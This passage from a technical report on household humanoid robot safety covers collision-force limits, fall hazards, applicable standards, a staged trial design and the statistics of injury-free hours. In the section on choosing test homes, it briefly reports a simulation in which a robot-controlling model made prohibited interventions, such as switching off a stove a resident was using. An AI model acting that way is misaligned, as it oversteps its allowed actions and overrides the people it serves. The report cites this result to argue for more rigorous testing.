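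ISO/TS 15066 approximates the robot's mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of whatever it is carrying. This makes some sense for an arm bolted to a bench, where the base stays still and the parts near it barely move, but it is crude even there. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured the impacts of two such arms and found that the force could vary by more than 100% within the area an arm can reach.

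A walking robot has no fixed base and its whole body moves towards the resident, so there is no physical reason to apply the shortcut, which would halve the assumed mass to 15 kg and raise the permitted speed by a quarter, to 0.54 m/s. The full 30 kg is a sensible assumption for a collision with the torso. An outstretched hand would strike with less mass behind it, and carrying a basket of laundry would add mass. The robot's legs may also keep pushing after contact. In the model, the force peaks after about 0.04 seconds. A network like Figure's could send eight commands in that time, but a heavy leg probably could not reverse.

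Finally, v is the speed at which the two bodies approach each other. A resident who walks at 1.4 m/s into a stationary robot experiences the same 920 N force. Limiting the robot's speed can't prevent this, but soft covers and keeping the robot out of doorways would help.

| Assumption | Highest speed within 280 N | Force at 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.43 m/s | 920 N |
| Robot's mass from the fixed-arm shortcut (15 kg) | 0.54 m/s | 730 N |
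| Resident's back against a counter | 0.32 m/s | 1,210 N |
| Chest twice as stiff | 0.30 m/s | 1,300 N |
| Robot with a cover as soft as the chest | 0.60 m/s | 650 N |

Staff can check the result by walking the robot into a force gauge fitted with a 25 N/mm spring. DGUV requires the gauge to stay fixed, so it behaves like a person against a wall and measures a higher force than a free-standing person would experience. At 0.43 m/s the model predicts about 370 N on the gauge, which corresponds to 280 N on a resident who can step back. A much higher reading would mean that the robot is pushing with its legs or that one of the inputs is wrong.

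### Softer, lighter or slower

Padding spreads the force over a larger area, which lowers the pressure. It also acts as a second spring, which makes the collision last longer and lowers the peak force. If the cover is as soft as the chest, the combined stiffness halves and the peak force falls by about 30%. That helps, but padding alone cannot make a speed of 1.4 m/s acceptable. To keep the force at 280 N, the cover would have to compress by about 11 cm. The foam would have to be thicker than that, and the robot would no longer fit through some doors.

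DGUV warns that a robot with a soft cover may easily pass the pressure test but still hit with enough force to overload tissue deeper in the body or knock the person over. The developer therefore has to measure both pressure and force.

Cutting the robot's mass also helps only gradually, because force depends on a square root here too. A robot that really weighed 15 kg could walk at 0.54 m/s within the limit, but it would have to weigh less than 2 kg to walk at 1.4 m/s. A lighter robot also does less damage when it falls and is easier to push away.

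Force is directly proportional to speed, so slowing the robot down is the most effective change, and it delays chores less than it seems. Crossing a five-metre room takes 12 seconds at 0.43 m/s instead of about four at full speed, but most chores involve standing at a sink or a bed, where walking speed hardly matters. The developer could let the robot walk faster when its sensors find nobody nearby, but then everyone's safety would depend on those sensors. In the first homes, a permanent cap of about 0.3 m/s, enforced outside the model, would also limit harm to the resident at the counter, even when the robot fails to notice her.

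### People and objects the limits do not fit

The cap is still based on healthy adults. ISO/TS 15066 applies only to industrial robots, although ISO says its principles may be useful elsewhere. The exclusions in the first part of the 2025 revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), include consumer products and places open to the public, to people of all ages or to adults who are not at work. They also include the hazards of mounting a robot on a mobile platform.

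Applying the formula to a child shows why these exclusions matter. Suppose a toddler weighs 12 kg and, for lack of a better value, has the same chest stiffness as an adult. Because she is light, the spring absorbs less energy before she starts to move, so the formula would permit a robot speed of 0.60 m/s, faster than for an adult. The collision would meet the force limit, but she would move backwards at 0.43 m/s, more than twice the speed of the adult in the base case, and probably fall. The developer needs a separate test of whether the robot can knock over small children and frail adults, who may break a hip when they fall.

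Children's heads are also at a dangerous height. A factory can keep an arm's movements well below a worker's face, and DGUV asks designers to exclude contact with the head. In a home, a toddler's face may be level with the robot's hands. If a hand and forearm strike with an effective mass of 3 kg, the adult values for a face (a limit of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a head mass of 4.4 kg) give a maximum speed of 0.18 m/s. At that speed, a robot would take a long time to fold a towel, so it would need to move faster and stop its arms when a small child is close. Developers cannot use pain studies to check whether even 0.18 m/s is acceptable for toddlers, because it would be unethical for researchers to hurt toddlers to find their pain limits.

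The object a robot holds can matter more than how hard the robot pushes. The pressure limit for the breastbone in a brief contact is 240 N per square centimetre. A knife tip with an area of one square millimetre reaches that limit at 2.4 N, about the weight of a glass of water, while the force limit would still allow 280 N. The pressure limit is also not meant for blades, since the volunteers in Mainz felt only a blunt plunger. The formula does not include temperature, so a robot carrying a pan of hot oil could satisfy every limit and still cause a severe burn. A heavy load adds to the moving mass, and DGUV considers large, angular or heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of operation.

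For such objects, the developer can use a lidded container, a sheath over the blade, or a rule that the robot never carries them while someone is within reach. Limiting the robot's force does not address semantic hazards, such as handing a knife to a person who should not have one.

### Falls and loss of power

The collision calculation also assumes that the robot stays upright. Suppose that it is 1.6 metres tall and that its weight is centred halfway up. If it topples, it releases:

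30 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 235 joules.

A robot walking at 0.43 m/s has less than 3 joules of kinetic energy, and a fall involves about 85 times as much. A rigid pole of the same height would hit the floor with its top moving at almost 7 m/s. Only part of the fall's energy would reach a person in the way, but a speed cap designed for walking does not reduce it. The robot could also end up lying on someone, and even with every motor off, its weight of 294 N is twice the force limit for a trapped chest. DGUV requires that anyone trapped by a robot have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the joints. That would help an adult push a 30 kg machine aside, but it might not help an 80-year-old and certainly would not help a toddler.

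Falls also undermine a long-standing rule of machine safety, which is to cut the power when something goes wrong. A factory arm without power can lock its brakes and stay where it is. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) explains that humanoids and other machines that must actively balance collapse when they lose power. An emergency stop that only cuts the power could therefore turn a minor problem into a severe injury.

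A robot needs some other safe state, a position it can reach and hold without endangering anyone. Standing still is a poor choice because it takes power and working balance software. Sitting or kneeling is better, since the robot can hold the position with its motors off and has less far to fall. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes an intermediate solution on an earlier version of Digit. When someone presses the emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling.

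Digit 5 goes further. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. It can also step aside or stand still, depending on what its sensors detect. The design is sensible, but the company's record does not yet show how well it works. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports a total of more than 65,000 operating hours, more than in the whole invented trial, but earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, so few of those hours would count as robot-hours. The article also says that robots with legs remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar ones on wheels. A developer whose trial homes have no stairs should therefore have to explain why the robot needs legs.

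Kneeling can also cause harm. A robot may come down on a crawling baby or a sleeping cat, and on a staircase it has nowhere to kneel. The hands need a separate rule because a gripper that has closed on a child's finger should open at once, while one holding a kettle should keep its grip as the legs fold. Pressing a single red button doesn't indicate which response is needed, so the robot needs a force sensor in the gripper and a release that a person can work by hand.

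The developer can test all this in the mock home. Staff cut the power when the robot is standing, in mid-stride, carrying a basket or on the stairs, and mark where it lands each time. For a robot 1.6 metres tall, the danger zone extends at least 1.6 metres in every direction on a flat floor and much further down a staircase. Staff then repeat the tests with a nearly empty battery, because the robot must always keep enough charge to kneel. If it cannot get down from the stairs safely, the developer should keep it off them.

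### Standards for homes and for robots that balance

ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), is a standard that applies to household robots. It covers robots that help people in daily life, including "mobile servant" robots, and physical contact between people and robots. It describes the robots' intended users as people of any age or capability, so it includes the children and frail adults missing from the factory standards. ISO confirmed the standard without changes in 2020, long before anyone could order a humanoid for the home.

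ISO's revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, widens the scope to cover commercial as well as personal use but still excludes industrial and medical robots. It had reached the final draft by June 2026, but Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that ISO had not yet published it.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean institute, thinks the revision avoids the hardest problem. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that nobody can establish a robot's safety by examining the machine alone, because the robot changes how people behave and their behaviour then changes what the robot does. The revision mentions some hazards of this kind, such as unpredictable movement, but Lee finds no binding criteria or test methods for them. Lee also asks whose way of walking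 counts as normal, and points out that older adults, often the main intended users, are not systematically included in the groups that write the standard.

The collision example illustrates Lee's point. A resident whose robot has stepped aside for her every day for two months may stop looking where she is going. If its sensors then miss her once, neither of them slows down. A field trial could reveal this, though a laboratory test would not, by comparing how closely residents pass the robot in the first week and in the tenth. Lee is less persuasive on restricting where a robot may work, objecting that a robot that is safe only in tidy rooms with healthy adults is not really a domestic robot. The objection is fair for a finished product, but a trial can reasonably begin under those conditions, provided that the developer doesn't present the results as evidence about families with toddlers.

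The most relevant text on balance and falls is ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for robots that need active control to stay upright. Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to 2028. ISO listed the standard as a committee draft in June 2026, and in September Le Fil Robotique found no announced publication date.

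ISO 25785-1 would not cover the invented trial even if it were finished. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the standard to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for household robots. The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, so a humanoid in a warehouse could fall outside it whenever a teleoperator is steering. Dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal are excluded too, and the kitchen equivalents would be drain cleaner and hot oil.

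The developer can still borrow contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, household hazards from ISO 13482 and balance requirements from the draft of ISO 25785-1. In the safety case, the developer then has to explain why each borrowed requirement holds in a home, and include a test result wherever the original document covered only adults at work.

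## Dividing the trial into stages

A developer needs evidence from homes to justify placing a robot in many of them, but can collect that evidence only by using the robot in some homes first. Companies that test self-driving cars and new drugs face the same problem, so they begin with few people at risk and close supervision, then expose more people as results come in. Household robots have little in common with cars or drugs, but a robot trial can borrow from both kinds of testing.

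### Self-driving cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on April 28, 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test its cars under controlled conditions, as close as practicable to the real ones, before using a public road. The company then needs a permit to test with a driver, who sits in the driver's seat, watches both the road and the system, and can take over immediately. Once its cars have covered 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a driver, the company can apply to test with the driver's seat empty.

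According to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the permit for cars with a driver aboard allows them on any public road in the state, but the driverless permit restricts them to a stated operational design domain, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and hours.

After another 50,000 miles without a driver, the company can apply to deploy. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* then requires it to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved domain. Trucks of 10,001 pounds or more need 500,000 miles in each phase, and vehicles that cannot exceed 25 miles an hour need 10,000.

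Each application must also describe the company's safety case, which the company must keep refining throughout the system's life, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). Before allowing deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the rules do not define this phrase, so approval depends heavily on how the DMV judges the safety case.

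The 50,000-mile requirement is smaller than it sounds. At an average of 25 miles an hour, it takes 2,000 hours, which is what the invented trial's full fleet would run in a week. Another law firm's analysis, Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says that no other state will require a set number of test miles. It also cites research that found it takes hundreds of millions of miles or more to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries. So 50,000 miles cannot show that a car is safer than a human driver, but they can expose faults that occur every few hundred or few thousand miles, while somebody is there to brake.

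A company that wants to take its driverless tests to a new area, type of road or time of day must first drive another 25,000 miles with a safety driver, even if the same car already drives alone elsewhere. Starting anything new under supervision is the most useful idea for robots, because households will keep asking for chores that nobody has tested.

### Drugs and medical devices

Drug trials proceed in phases that differ in purpose as well as size. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out what dose they can tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. In phase 3, they compare it with an existing treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of patients, which can also reveal less common side effects. In phase 4, they follow patients after approval, when the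 drug reaches enough people for rare or slow harms to appear.

For a robot, this means that the first homes should answer a question about injuries and leave the quality of its towel-folding for later.

Medical devices follow a shorter path that suits robots better, because engineers improve a device as they learn. In an early feasibility study, doctors try a device whose design is not yet final, usually on fewer than ten patients at first. A later feasibility study uses a nearly final design and helps researchers plan the pivotal study, which tests the device for a stated use on enough patients to support a statistical conclusion.

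The strongest argument for starting with very few people comes from a drug trial. On March 13, 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy men TGN1412, an experimental antibody for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. *Living in LALA land?*, a history of such antibodies, recounts that the drug set off a life-threatening immune reaction in all six and left some with permanent injuries. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had not harmed monkeys, according to *Beyond Body Weight*. The researchers infused the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before the researchers could see the first man's reaction and stop.

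*TGN1412*, a review of the disaster, adds that the monkeys had shown a weak version of the same immune reaction, which should have made the researchers more cautious. A robot developer should likewise treat near misses in the mock home as a reason for caution. If the robot brushes against a dummy twice in 200 runs, a pass mark that counts only injuries will miss both contacts.

European regulators responded with guidance on first trials in humans, which they revised in 2017. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* explains two of its methods. In sentinel dosing, one person receives the drug before the rest of the group. In staggering, researchers wait a set time between dosing one person or small group and dosing the next. *TRUE-1*, the protocol for a trial of a snakebite treatment in Kenya, uses both. In one group, a single volunteer takes the drug first and the other seven wait at least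 24 hours, and in the next group the wait is 72 hours.

The right gap between participants depends on how long the harm takes to show. In *AAV mini-dystrophin gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, researchers waited at least six weeks between the first two participants at each dose. They shortened the gap to three weeks if no safety concern had appeared. At the higher dose, they shortened it to one week after six participants in a row had triggered no pause.

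Some harms appear only with repeated exposure. The 2017 revision followed the death of a volunteer in a French trial run by the company Bial, and *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* notes that he died in the multiple-dose part of the trial. A robot could likewise operate safely for its first week and hurt someone in the third month, when the residents have stopped watching it. Each stage therefore needs a minimum number of weeks as well as robot-hours, because a large fleet could accumulate the hours within days, before people became less careful around the robots.

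### Where the comparisons fail

The developer has to count a robot's hours separately for each chore, because no number of hours spent folding towels can substitute for an hour spent carrying soup past a toddler. Adding up a car's miles makes some sense because a car has only one task.

The safety driver is also better placed to intervene than anyone supervising a robot, because the driver has a foot near the brake. An attendant in a home may be two metres from the robot, which can topple and hit the floor in little more than a second. A robot therefore needs a restricted operating domain even when someone is watching it, although California can let a supervised car onto any public road.

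Before reviewers move a trial up a stage, they should hear the residents' own accounts through someone who doesn't work for the developer. If a robot knocks an old man over at home, the only evidence may be his account and video that the developer holds. Bad behavior is easier to spot on the road, where drivers, cyclists and pedestrians share a set of rules and many of them would notice a car that ran a red light. Homes have no shared code like this, and a pile of papers that one family considers clutter may be how another family files its documents.

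Drug trials are an imperfect guide for robot trials because a developer can replace a robot's model overnight, while every patient in a drug trial receives the same compound. California's rules for self-driving cars don't solve this problem. Companies must tell the DMV which software version each test car uses, but the DMV treats the version as only a "marker in time" and doesn't list software updates among the changes that require more test miles. The sequence for medical devices is a better guide. A robot developer could change the model freely in the mock home, then freeze it during each later stage except for urgent safety fixes.

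A robot can also injure a guest who never agreed to take part in the trial, whereas a drug enters only the body of the person who agreed to take it. A bad reaction to a drug may come from something unusual about that person, but every robot in the fleet runs the same model, so one serious event in one home is evidence about all the robots.

### Six stages for a household robot

The table lists a sequence of stages that the developer of the invented trial could use. The details would vary with the robot, and the hours needed at each stage require a separate calculation.

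| Stage | Operating domain | Excluded people and tasks | Evidence for moving up | Conditions for moving back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mock home | All planned chores, with staged hazards, adult staff and dummies | Children and the public; real boiling water and toxic chemicals | The robot meets every pass mark and comes to rest safely after each power cut | Staff find a hazard that the tests left out: return to simulation |
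| 2. Homes of the developer's staff | Five chores on one floor, with an attendant | Children, frail adults and guests; stairs, heat, blades and cleaning products | No injury above class 1, and a known cause for every safety intervention | A class 2 injury, or a near miss that could have been class 3: return to the mock home |
| 3. Consenting homes with an attendant | The same five chores, only during the attendant's visits | The same people and tasks | Safety interventions are rare in every type of home, including during failed chores | The same events as in stage 2, or the same near miss in two homes |
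| 4. Remote supervision | The same chores, only while a supervisor is connected | Anyone who could not get away from the robot or stop it | Supervisors catch staged problems in time, and the chores proposed for stage 5 need no safety interventions | A supervisor misses a hazard, or the robot keeps moving after losing its connection: the attendant returns |
| 5. Unsupervised work | Two chores, such as towels and toys, in approved rooms | All other chores, and anyone excluded from stage 4 | The agreed hours and weeks pass with no event that could have been class 3 or 4 | Any such event: the chore goes back to stage 4 or lower in every home |
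| 6. Wider release | Proven chores in the types of home tested | Untested chores, homes and groups of people | Each addition climbs its own ladder | Follow-up finds a rare or slow harm: the developer withdraws the chore from every robot |

The developer needs realistic hazards for the mock home. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) describes 91 dangerous household scenes drawn from safety standards and home-insurance surveys. The scenes combine a source of danger with people, animals or objects at risk. They cover only work at a table, so the developer would have to add falls and collisions.

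Trials in staff homes provide better evidence about how the robot copes with rooms than about how it copes with people. The homes have real carpets, clutter and bad lighting, and the residents know the robot well enough to report faults precisely. But an engineer also knows how to phrase a request and when to step aside, and may not want to criticise an employer's product. 1X appears to have a similar stage in its "Internal Home Testing".

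When an attendant grabs the robot's arm as it swings towards a glass, nobody knows whether the robot would have stopped on its own. Staff can recreate the scene in the mock home with a plastic cup and let the arm swing. If the robot knocks the cup over in most repeats, they count the intervention as a near miss.

Failed chores need as much attention as successful ones. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a household robot should keep to its safety requirements even in unfamiliar situations and when it cannot finish the task. For example, a robot that fails to make a bed can safely let go of the sheet, but it could hurt a resident sitting on the other end if it keeps pulling.

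The developer should change only one thing at a time: the supervision, the chores or the people. When a remote supervisor replaces the attendant, the robot should keep the same chores. If it also started a new chore and near misses increased, nobody could tell which change had caused the increase.

Each chore can move through the stages separately. A robot might fold towels unsupervised in the morning and load the dishwasher that afternoon with an attendant beside it. California similarly requires a company with a driverless permit to keep a valid permit for testing with a driver.

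Households with children or frail adults need to progress through the stages separately. After further tests with dummies, they would start at stage 3 with an attendant, even if the robot already works alone for healthy adults. Excluding them permanently would make the early stages safer, but it would make the product more dangerous because families with toddlers will buy the robot too.

When the robot is released more widely, a lock outside the model should restrict it to chores proven in trials, much as California requires limits on deployed self-driving cars. This will annoy owners, because the robot will refuse chores it could probably do, such as carrying soup upstairs when the developer has tested it only with towels. But without the lock, each owner would in effect be testing the robot on new chores with no attendant present.

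Returning to an earlier stage should be routine, with a known procedure for advancing again. The drug TGN1412 returned to trials under another name. According to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*, researchers developed a laboratory test that measured the immune reaction more accurately, then restarted at a significantly lower dose. A robot developer can similarly reproduce the failure in the mock home, add a permanent test for it, fix it, and restart with fewer homes and closer supervision.

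### How a workplace ladder differs

A warehouse robot can start its trial behind a barrier, but few families would accept a barrier in their living room. The warehouse trial could begin in a mock work area and then move to the developer's own warehouse. Next would come a customer's site, first with barriers and then with an attendant instead. After that, trained employees would share the floor with the robot without an attendant. Temporary workers, visitors and night cleaners would join them in the last stage.

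The hard step is removing the barrier between the robot and people. Hours a robot works behind a barrier, like those at BMW's plant, don't count as robot-hours, so the count should start from zero when people can reach the machine. The same applies to hours a robot works at night in an empty building.

In other ways a workplace is an easier setting. The employer can mark walkways, train everybody who enters and keep the floor clear. Co-workers can see what happened and press a stop button, so remote supervision may be reasonable sooner than in a home. But the loads are heavier, forklifts share the space, and employees may find it harder than householders to say no.

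Robots also accumulate hours faster in workplaces than in homes. A robot working two eight-hour shifts a day, five days a week, runs for 80 hours, as much as four of the trial's homes combined. But those hours all come from one building and may not count as evidence for another. California has a rule for a similar problem, because it lets truck companies drive up to 400,000 of their 500,000 test miles out of state. The DMV accepts those miles if the driving conditions are the same or comparable, based on road type, speeds, climate and signs. A warehouse operator could compare floor surfaces, aisle widths, loads and forklift traffic between sites. If these differ much, the robot should start with an attendant at the new site.

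### Three homes before the other 97

The 100 homes in the invented trial belong to stage 3 and later, so the developer will already have tested the robot in the mock home and staff homes. One household then starts alone, as the sentinel volunteer. If no concerns arise in its first 20 robot-hours, two more households join, and the three run together for four weeks. At the end of those four weeks, the trial has a total of 260 robot-hours.

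About 250 hours of operation is enough to reveal common problems. A fault that occurs once in 50 hours should appear about five times, while one that occurs once in 10,000 hours will probably not appear at all. Good results in three homes therefore justify adding a few more homes, but not all of the remaining 97 at once.

| Start of week | New homes | Total homes | Robot-hours at the next review |
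|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 260 |
| 7 | 7 | 10 | 1,120 |
| 12 | 20 | 30 | 3,720 |
| 17 | 70 | 100 | 52,000, at the end of the trial |

From the second group onwards, the schedule allows four weeks for operation and one week for review. Robots already in homes keep working during the review week. Every home still gets its 26 weeks, so the total stays at 52,000 robot-hours, but the trial takes 42 weeks instead of 26.

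The robot schedule roughly triples the number of homes at each stage, while drug researchers usually raise doses in smaller steps. *Designing integrated early-phase protocols to reduce substantial modifications*, a consensus paper from Germany, says that once a dose has a biological effect, an increase of more than twofold needs thorough justification. Tripling the number of homes is easier to defend than tripling a dose, because a higher dose increases the risk to each volunteer. An extra home leaves the risk in the other homes unchanged, although it increases the number of people an undiscovered fault could hurt.

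Suppose a fault injures someone in one home in ten during the first month. If all 100 homes start together, about ten households have an injury before the first monthly review. If only three homes start, there is a 73% chance that nobody is hurt and the fault goes unnoticed. With 30 homes, that chance is 4%, and about three households have an injury. Although three homes alone would probably miss the fault, the staggered start would probably catch it before the last 70 robots arrived.

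The number of attendants needed is another reason to start small. Three homes need 60 attended hours a week, which two people can cover. All 100 homes would need 2,000 hours a week, or 50 people working full time. If each later home has an attendant for its first two weeks, the final group of 70 still needs 35 attendants at once. A developer that can't hire that many should split the group rather than shorten the visits.

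The developer should also try each reduction in supervision in three homes first, but not always the same three. By week 20, the first households will have more experience with the robot than anyone else in the trial, so at least one of the homes testing unsupervised work should have joined recently.

The German consensus paper also recommends listing each decision point in the protocol, with the minimum data needed, the time allowed for evaluation and the people responsible. For week 6, the entry could require complete logs from all three homes, a classified cause for every safety intervention and an interview with each resident. The monitoring board would then have five working days to recommend adding seven homes, waiting or returning to an earlier stage.

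A fall in week 9, for example, could move the trial back to an earlier stage. A robot trips on the edge of a rug and lands where a resident was standing a moment earlier. Nobody is hurt, but the fall could have broken her hip, so staff log it as class 0, potential class 3. They stop all ten robots, reproduce the fall on a similar rug in the mock home, and find that the robot lifts its feet too little when it carries a basket. After they fix this and run a new series of tests, one home restarts with an attendant. The other nine restart only if the trial in that home goes well, and the next 20 wait.

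### Do stages delay useful robots?

The staggered start adds 16 weeks to this trial, plus the attendants' wages. People who object to stages are right that delay also harms people, though incident logs don't record those harms. Someone who can't bend down to pick up laundry might benefit from a robot this year, and a company with little money may not survive a long trial.

They are less convincing when they assume that a faster start means an earlier product. A severe injury in a fleet of 100 homes could stop the whole trial for much longer than 16 weeks, and the developer would have to fix the fault anyway. A large early fleet also produces a lot of evidence of the same common faults, which three homes would have revealed for less money.

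Badly designed stages can waste time. California requires a permit modification for seven kinds of change, including a change to the days of operation, and Covington warns companies to allow for the extra mileage and paperwork. A similar rule for robots could make a developer repeat weeks of tests before a household robot could fold towels on an extra day of the week. The evidence required for a change should depend on the hazard it introduces. Adding a day requires almost no new evidence if the same people are at home, but a robot that will handle a pan of hot water for the first time needs to go through every stage.

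The developer can save more time by running ladders in parallel. Staff can test dishwashing in the mock home while robots fold towels in 30 households. Review deadlines also help, provided that the next stage still waits for approval if reviewers miss one.

### Will developers choose easy homes?

There is a strong incentive to choose easy test sites, because a robot will perform better in a tidy apartment with wide doorways and two patient engineers on hand than in a farmhouse with three dogs. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot foundation models, reports that current models still tend to memorise their training scenes instead of generalising from them. Success in familiar surroundings can therefore be misleading.

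A simulation suggests how much a robot's performance could drop in new homes. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Gemma, an open model from Google, as the controller of a household robot, first in one main house and then in ten others. Across 174 combinations of house and task in the other houses, the model succeeded in 42.0%. If it had done as well on each task as it did in the main house, it would have succeeded in 60.3%. A simple scripted program had completed all 174, so the tasks were possible in those layouts.

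The safety results changed more. The model made no prohibited interventions in the main house, but it made them in 15 runs in the other homes. In seven of the eight homes where the researchers tried one cooking task, it switched off the stove while a resident was using it. A trial in the main house alone would have missed these interventions. These results come from one model in simulated homes, with one run per pairing, so the percentages may not hold for real robots.

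It is legitimate to select the first three homes to limit the damage a mistake would do, so they should have healthy adults and no stairs. They need not be homes where mistakes are unlikely. One could have a narrow kitchen and another a floor covered in toys. The robot will have more difficulty in those rooms, which is useful while an attendant is there.

The developer should not make the final choice of the other 97. It could recruit 300 eligible households and let someone independent draw the sample, with minimum numbers of small kitchens, cluttered rooms and homes with pets. It should also publish how many households it turned away and why, because buyers ought to know if, for example, it rejected 200 homes for having hallways that were too narrow.

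The limit on wider release gives the developer a commercial reason to cooperate. California requires test miles throughout the intended operational design domain, so a company that tests only on wide suburban streets can't use those miles to open a service downtown. If the same rule applies to robots, a developer that chooses 100 tidy apartments for its trial can sell only to people whose homes are similarly tidy.

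## Working out how many hours, homes and tasks a stage needs

The developer chooses homes by a fair draw, but also has to decide how many the trial needs. That depends on how much evidence of safety a stage without injuries provides, which for rare injuries is less than most people expect.

### What a clean record proves

Let p be the chance that the robot seriously injures someone in any one hour. It gets through one hour safely with probability 1 − p, and through T hours with probability (1 − p)^T. If p were high, a long clean record would be a fluke. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. The highest value that survives satisfies:

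(1 − p)^T = 0.05

T × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves:

p ≈ 3/T.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After T hours with no events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T per hour. The table applies the rule to the review points of the invented trial and to a much longer trial.

| Robot-hours without a serious injury | Highest rate not ruled out | What that rate would mean in one home |
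|---|---|---|
| 260 | 1.2 per 100 hours | An injury every 4 weeks |
| 1,120 | 2.7 per 1,000 hours | An injury every 19 weeks |
| 3,720 | 8.1 per 10,000 hours | An injury every 14 months |
| 52,000 | 5.8 per 100,000 hours | An injury every 17 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 per million hours | An injury every 960 years |

At the upper bound of one serious injury per home every 17 years, 100 homes would have about six a year. The true rate could be far lower, because the bound is only the highest rate that the trial results cannot rule out. But a trial with no serious injuries is weak evidence of safety. A robot that seriously injured someone once every 100,000 hours on average would still have a 59% chance of completing all 52,000 hours without a serious injury.

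Existing pilots provide even less evidence of safety. Salvador gives a total of roughly 1,250 hours for BMW's pilot. Even if people had been within a robot's reach for all of that time and nobody had been hurt, that would rule out only rates above 2.4 injuries per 1,000 hours.

To show a serious injury rate below one per million hours, the developer needs about 3 million hours without one. The 100 homes would take 29 years to supply those hours, and about 2,900 homes would take one year. If one serious injury occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7, and the developer needs 4.7 million hours.

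A robot that is safer than the limit requires could easily fail such a test. If its true rate of serious injuries were half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without one. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need a trial of about 19 million hours that allowed up to 12 serious injuries.

The rule works for tasks as well as hours. If none of the trial's 1,560 kitchen cleanings with bleach and ammonia in reach produces gas, the developer can claim only that the rate is below one in 520. The mock home is a better place to establish a lower limit. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 runs without gas, or 500 hours at ten minutes each.

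All these figures assume that the rate stays constant, although residents may grow less careful and the developer may change the model.

### What self-driving cars needed

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 92 million miles or so. Self-driving cars would have to drive three times that distance, 275 million miles, without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this.

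Harder questions take much more driving. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. If self-driving cars were 20% safer than human drivers, researchers would need 11 billion miles for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale.

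Driverless taxis have since driven almost as far as the simplest calculation requires. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By its figures, about three of its cars were in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while average human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance. This 95% reduction takes far fewer miles to detect than the 20% difference that Kalra and Paddock assumed. An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

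These results don't complete the 275-million-mile test, because Waymo's category combines deaths with serious injuries. They are also consistent with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, since Waymo collected this evidence while carrying passengers and uses a safety case to decide whether its software is ready for the road. Robot developers should likewise expect to get most of their evidence about severe injuries after the field trial ends.

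### Why homes count for more than hours

The rule of three assumes that each hour is an independent test, but the 520 hours in one home all involve the same kitchen, staircase and family. A second week of walking safely past the same dog adds little information about whether the robot is safe around other dogs.

In the extreme case, all the danger lies in a few unusual homes, perhaps those with loose stair carpets, where the robot would hurt someone within six months. If 100 homes finish the trial without an injury, the rule of three gives 3/100, so up to 3% of all homes could be dangerous in this way. Continuing the trial in the same homes for another year would not lower that figure, but adding another 100 homes, also without an injury, would halve it. So 2,900 homes for one year provide better evidence than 100 homes for 29 years, although both supply 3 million hours.

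Success rates have the same problem, and here it is easy to calculate. The within-home correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results in one home are. At zero, one result in a home carries no information about the next, and at one, everything in a home succeeds or fails together. With m tasks in each home, the number of independent tasks that the results are worth is:

effective sample = total tasks / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

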